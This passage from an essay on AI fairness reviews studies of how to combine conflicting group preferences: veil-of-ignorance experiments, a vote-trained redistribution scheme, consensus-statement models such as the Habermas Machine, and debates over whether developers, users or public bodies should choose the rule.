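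A bigger limitation is that participants had only two options. In the running example, someone who prefers B would have to choose between a rule that selects A and one that selects C. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered more choices in an older experiment about income, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes. Students in 34 groups of five considered maximising the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a cap on inequality. Weidinger and colleagues note that this line of work found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, a rule that can select B.

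*NormCoRe* repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents' judgements could differ from people's and depended on the underlying model and the language used, so a developer can't safely use such agents to find out which rule people want.

A more recent study suggests that people's dislike of inequality goes beyond their dislike of risk. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the UK to choose between different levels and distributions of life satisfaction. Most were averse to risk in their own lives and more averse to inequality across society. If people judged a society only as a gamble on their own place in it, as Harsanyi's thought experiment asks them to, the two aversions should be about equal. But the questions about personal risk concerned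 medical decisions, so part of the difference may come from the medical setting. Neither this study nor Weidinger's found much connection between people's choices and their politics.

### A redistribution scheme trained on votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people vote on outcomes they had experienced. In each round of their game, one of four players started with 10 coins, and the other three had between 2 and 10 each. Each player decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a redistribution scheme divided it among the players.

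The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and to vote according to how much they received relative to their starting coins. They then used reinforcement learning to find the scheme that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people played under this scheme and a rival one, and voted on which to play again.

| Rival scheme | How it divided the fund | Vote for the AI-designed scheme |
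|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| AI-designed, but trained with perfectly rational simulated players | Mostly to the poorer players when starting coins were unequal | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | As each referee saw fit | 62.4% |

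The winning scheme resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. In a vote between the two schemes when three players had only 2 coins each, it got 47.4%, which is not reliably different from a tie.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes could lead to a "tyranny of the majority", but think the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. In the running example, the disadvantaged group is the minority, and maximising votes selects A.

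The rich player also had a protection that members of N lack, because the other players depended on the rich player's contributions. The scheme trained with rational players largely ignored the rich player, who soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out. If members of N stop using an assistant, members of M lose nothing. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, but someone would have to decide how much protection to add.

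A successor study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), changed the objective and trained a scheme for sharing a common resource to maximise the players' total return. In both studies, the researchers chose the objective and the AI discovered a scheme to maximise it.

### Consensus statements chosen by different rules

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues tested welfare functions directly. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that groups of four or five people in the UK could agree on. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and the model drafted 16 candidate statements. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each candidate,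 and a welfare function combined these predictions to choose a statement.

When the welfare function was the average, people preferred the best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65% of the time. The statements also reflected individual opinions, since participants whose opinions were not given to the model rated their agreement about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those whose opinions were.

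The choice between the average, Nash welfare and maximin made no reliable difference to people's average agreement or to that of the strongest dissenter. In the only statistically significant comparison, maximin produced lower agreement for the strongest dissenter than the average did, even though maximin is meant to favour that person. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules tended to have similar effects because maximising the average already increased dissenters' agreement.

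The design may also have made it hard for maximin to work. The researchers assumed that predicted scores were comparable between people, but the reward model learned only from comparisons of statements, which don't fix the zero points that maximin needs. The result is weak evidence that the choice of rule rarely matters, particularly for decisions where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The successor to this system, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), uses votes instead of adding up scores. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes its two stages. The system first predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts and keeps the winner under the Schulze rule, a voting method that picks the option that beats each of the others by majority, if there is one. It repeats this to produce four statements. The members then rank these statements themselves, and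 the Schulze rule picks the final one. This avoids comparing different people's scores, but it would select A in the running example.

In practice, minorities did better than this suggests. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to each group's size. After members criticised these drafts, the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional share. The voting rule was the same at both stages, so the way the model drafts statements must also affect whose views they reflect.

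Critics object to the aim as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus can conflict with deliberation, and Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data, optimisation target and aggregation method reflects a particular view of what deliberation is for.

### What people's views can justify

If every study found that most people behind a veil of ignorance choose maximin, the result would match Rawls's view, but Harsanyi could still reply that these people had reasoned badly. Such studies can't settle that dispute or show that choosing behind a veil is fair, which needs a separate argument. Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can't conclusively answer the normative question. They told PsyPost in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023)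 that how to choose values for technology fairly was still an open question.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. The effect of the veil disappeared when the principles had neutral labels. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2025) found that people who had seen a framework for evaluating decisions by their utility chose different fairness measures from people who had not. Whoever writes the explanation can therefore influence the result, but adding explanation isn't necessarily manipulation, since people may need it to understand the options.

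Public opinion still matters when choosing a rule. If people keep supporting a rule even when it leaves them worse off, as many did in Weidinger's second study, a developer has some reason to think they could accept it. Such evidence can also undermine a developer's claim that users want only the highest average.

### What developers say they do

Developers acknowledge that people's values conflict. In a post about the veil experiments, Google DeepMind (2023) said there was no consensus on a single set of values to govern AI. But explicit rules for handling the conflict are less established. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes some work on alternatives such as MaxMin-RLHF as at the preprint stage rather than settled practice.

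Developers' published guidelines often address conflicts within a single conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 both explain how a model should treat instructions from its developer, from businesses that build on the model, and from users. This helps when a business and its customer want different things, but it doesn't settle which answer the developer should train the model to give when two groups of users send the same prompt and want different answers.

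In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used a distributive rule to help select principles for a chatbot. They asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles and vote on them, and software grouped the participants by voting pattern. The organisers favoured principles with a high "group-aware consensus" score, which multiplies the groups' approval rates together.

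The organisers scored each principle by multiplying the two groups' approval rates. This is Nash welfare with equal weight for each group and approval in place of utility. A principle with 65% approval in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.39, higher than the 0.36 for one with 90% and 40%, even if the first group is much larger. The organisers used this rule to choose principles, so it did not guarantee that the trained model would serve both groups well.

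### Who counts as the public

A developer who wants public input has to decide whose input to seek. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes several possible answers.

Users are the easiest group to study, because their conversations show what they do with an assistant. Dai has studied them through posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, though she calls ChatGPT's users a very particular choice of public. Conversation records rarely show why people asked or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who tried the assistant, found it useless and stopped. If those people are mostly members of N, the developer will underestimate how many people policy A fails.

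Surveys can reach people who don't use AI and ask them about specific trade-offs, but the setting is less natural. Dai also questions who takes part, since academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states. She considers opinion polls useful mainly as rough guides. Even so, they can reveal large differences. For example, AI experts and Claude users were mostly positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was mostly negative.

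Developers could also invite reports from anyone. This can uncover problems that survey designers didn't think to ask about, including harm to people who have never used the system. But people with more time and confidence will probably report more often, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people a policy harms. Reports are therefore more useful for discovering which groups a rule should protect than for estimating the size of those groups, which surveys do better.

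### Developers, users or public bodies

The argument for letting developers choose the rule is that they can find out which policies are achievable, what each would cost, and whether a trained model meets a floor. They can also correct mistakes quickly. But their interests may differ from those of the people affected. If members of N would pay for an assistant with policy A because they have no better option, a company loses nothing by choosing A. Competition protects members of N only if another company finds it worthwhile to offer B or C.

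Users know best what they want for themselves, and they can choose between assistants or adjust an assistant's settings if they know the options exist. Like personalisation, leaving the decision to users fails when the effects fall on someone else. For example, the users of a hospital's kidney-allocation system are doctors and administrators, and patients cannot choose its settings.

Public bodies can represent people who are not customers, and voters can remove the officials in charge. These bodies can also impose the same floor on every developer, so that none loses business by meeting it.

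Scholars disagree about whether principles of justice such as Rawls's apply to companies. Rawls meant his principles for what he called the basic structure of society. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some scholars include in that structure only institutions that can legally coerce people, while others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. On the second view, the principles could apply to an AI company if enough people depended on its models for work, education or public services.

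Public control has its own dangers. An elected majority can neglect N just as a company can, and a government that controls how assistants answer political questions could bias the answers in its own favour. An assistant may also serve people in many countries whose governments disagree. Koster and colleagues distinguish between designing a policy and implementing it. They present their method as a way to develop proposals and reject the idea of AI systems making policy without human intervention.

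These arguments support giving different decisions to different authorities. Users can choose how an assistant talks to them, while public bodies, with the people affected, are better placed to set rules for allocating kidneys or public benefits. The developer of a general-purpose assistant will still make many of the choices about it, and can at least publish the rule along with its groups, weights and zero point. If the developer says only that the model "puts the worst-off first", readers will learn little about who gains.
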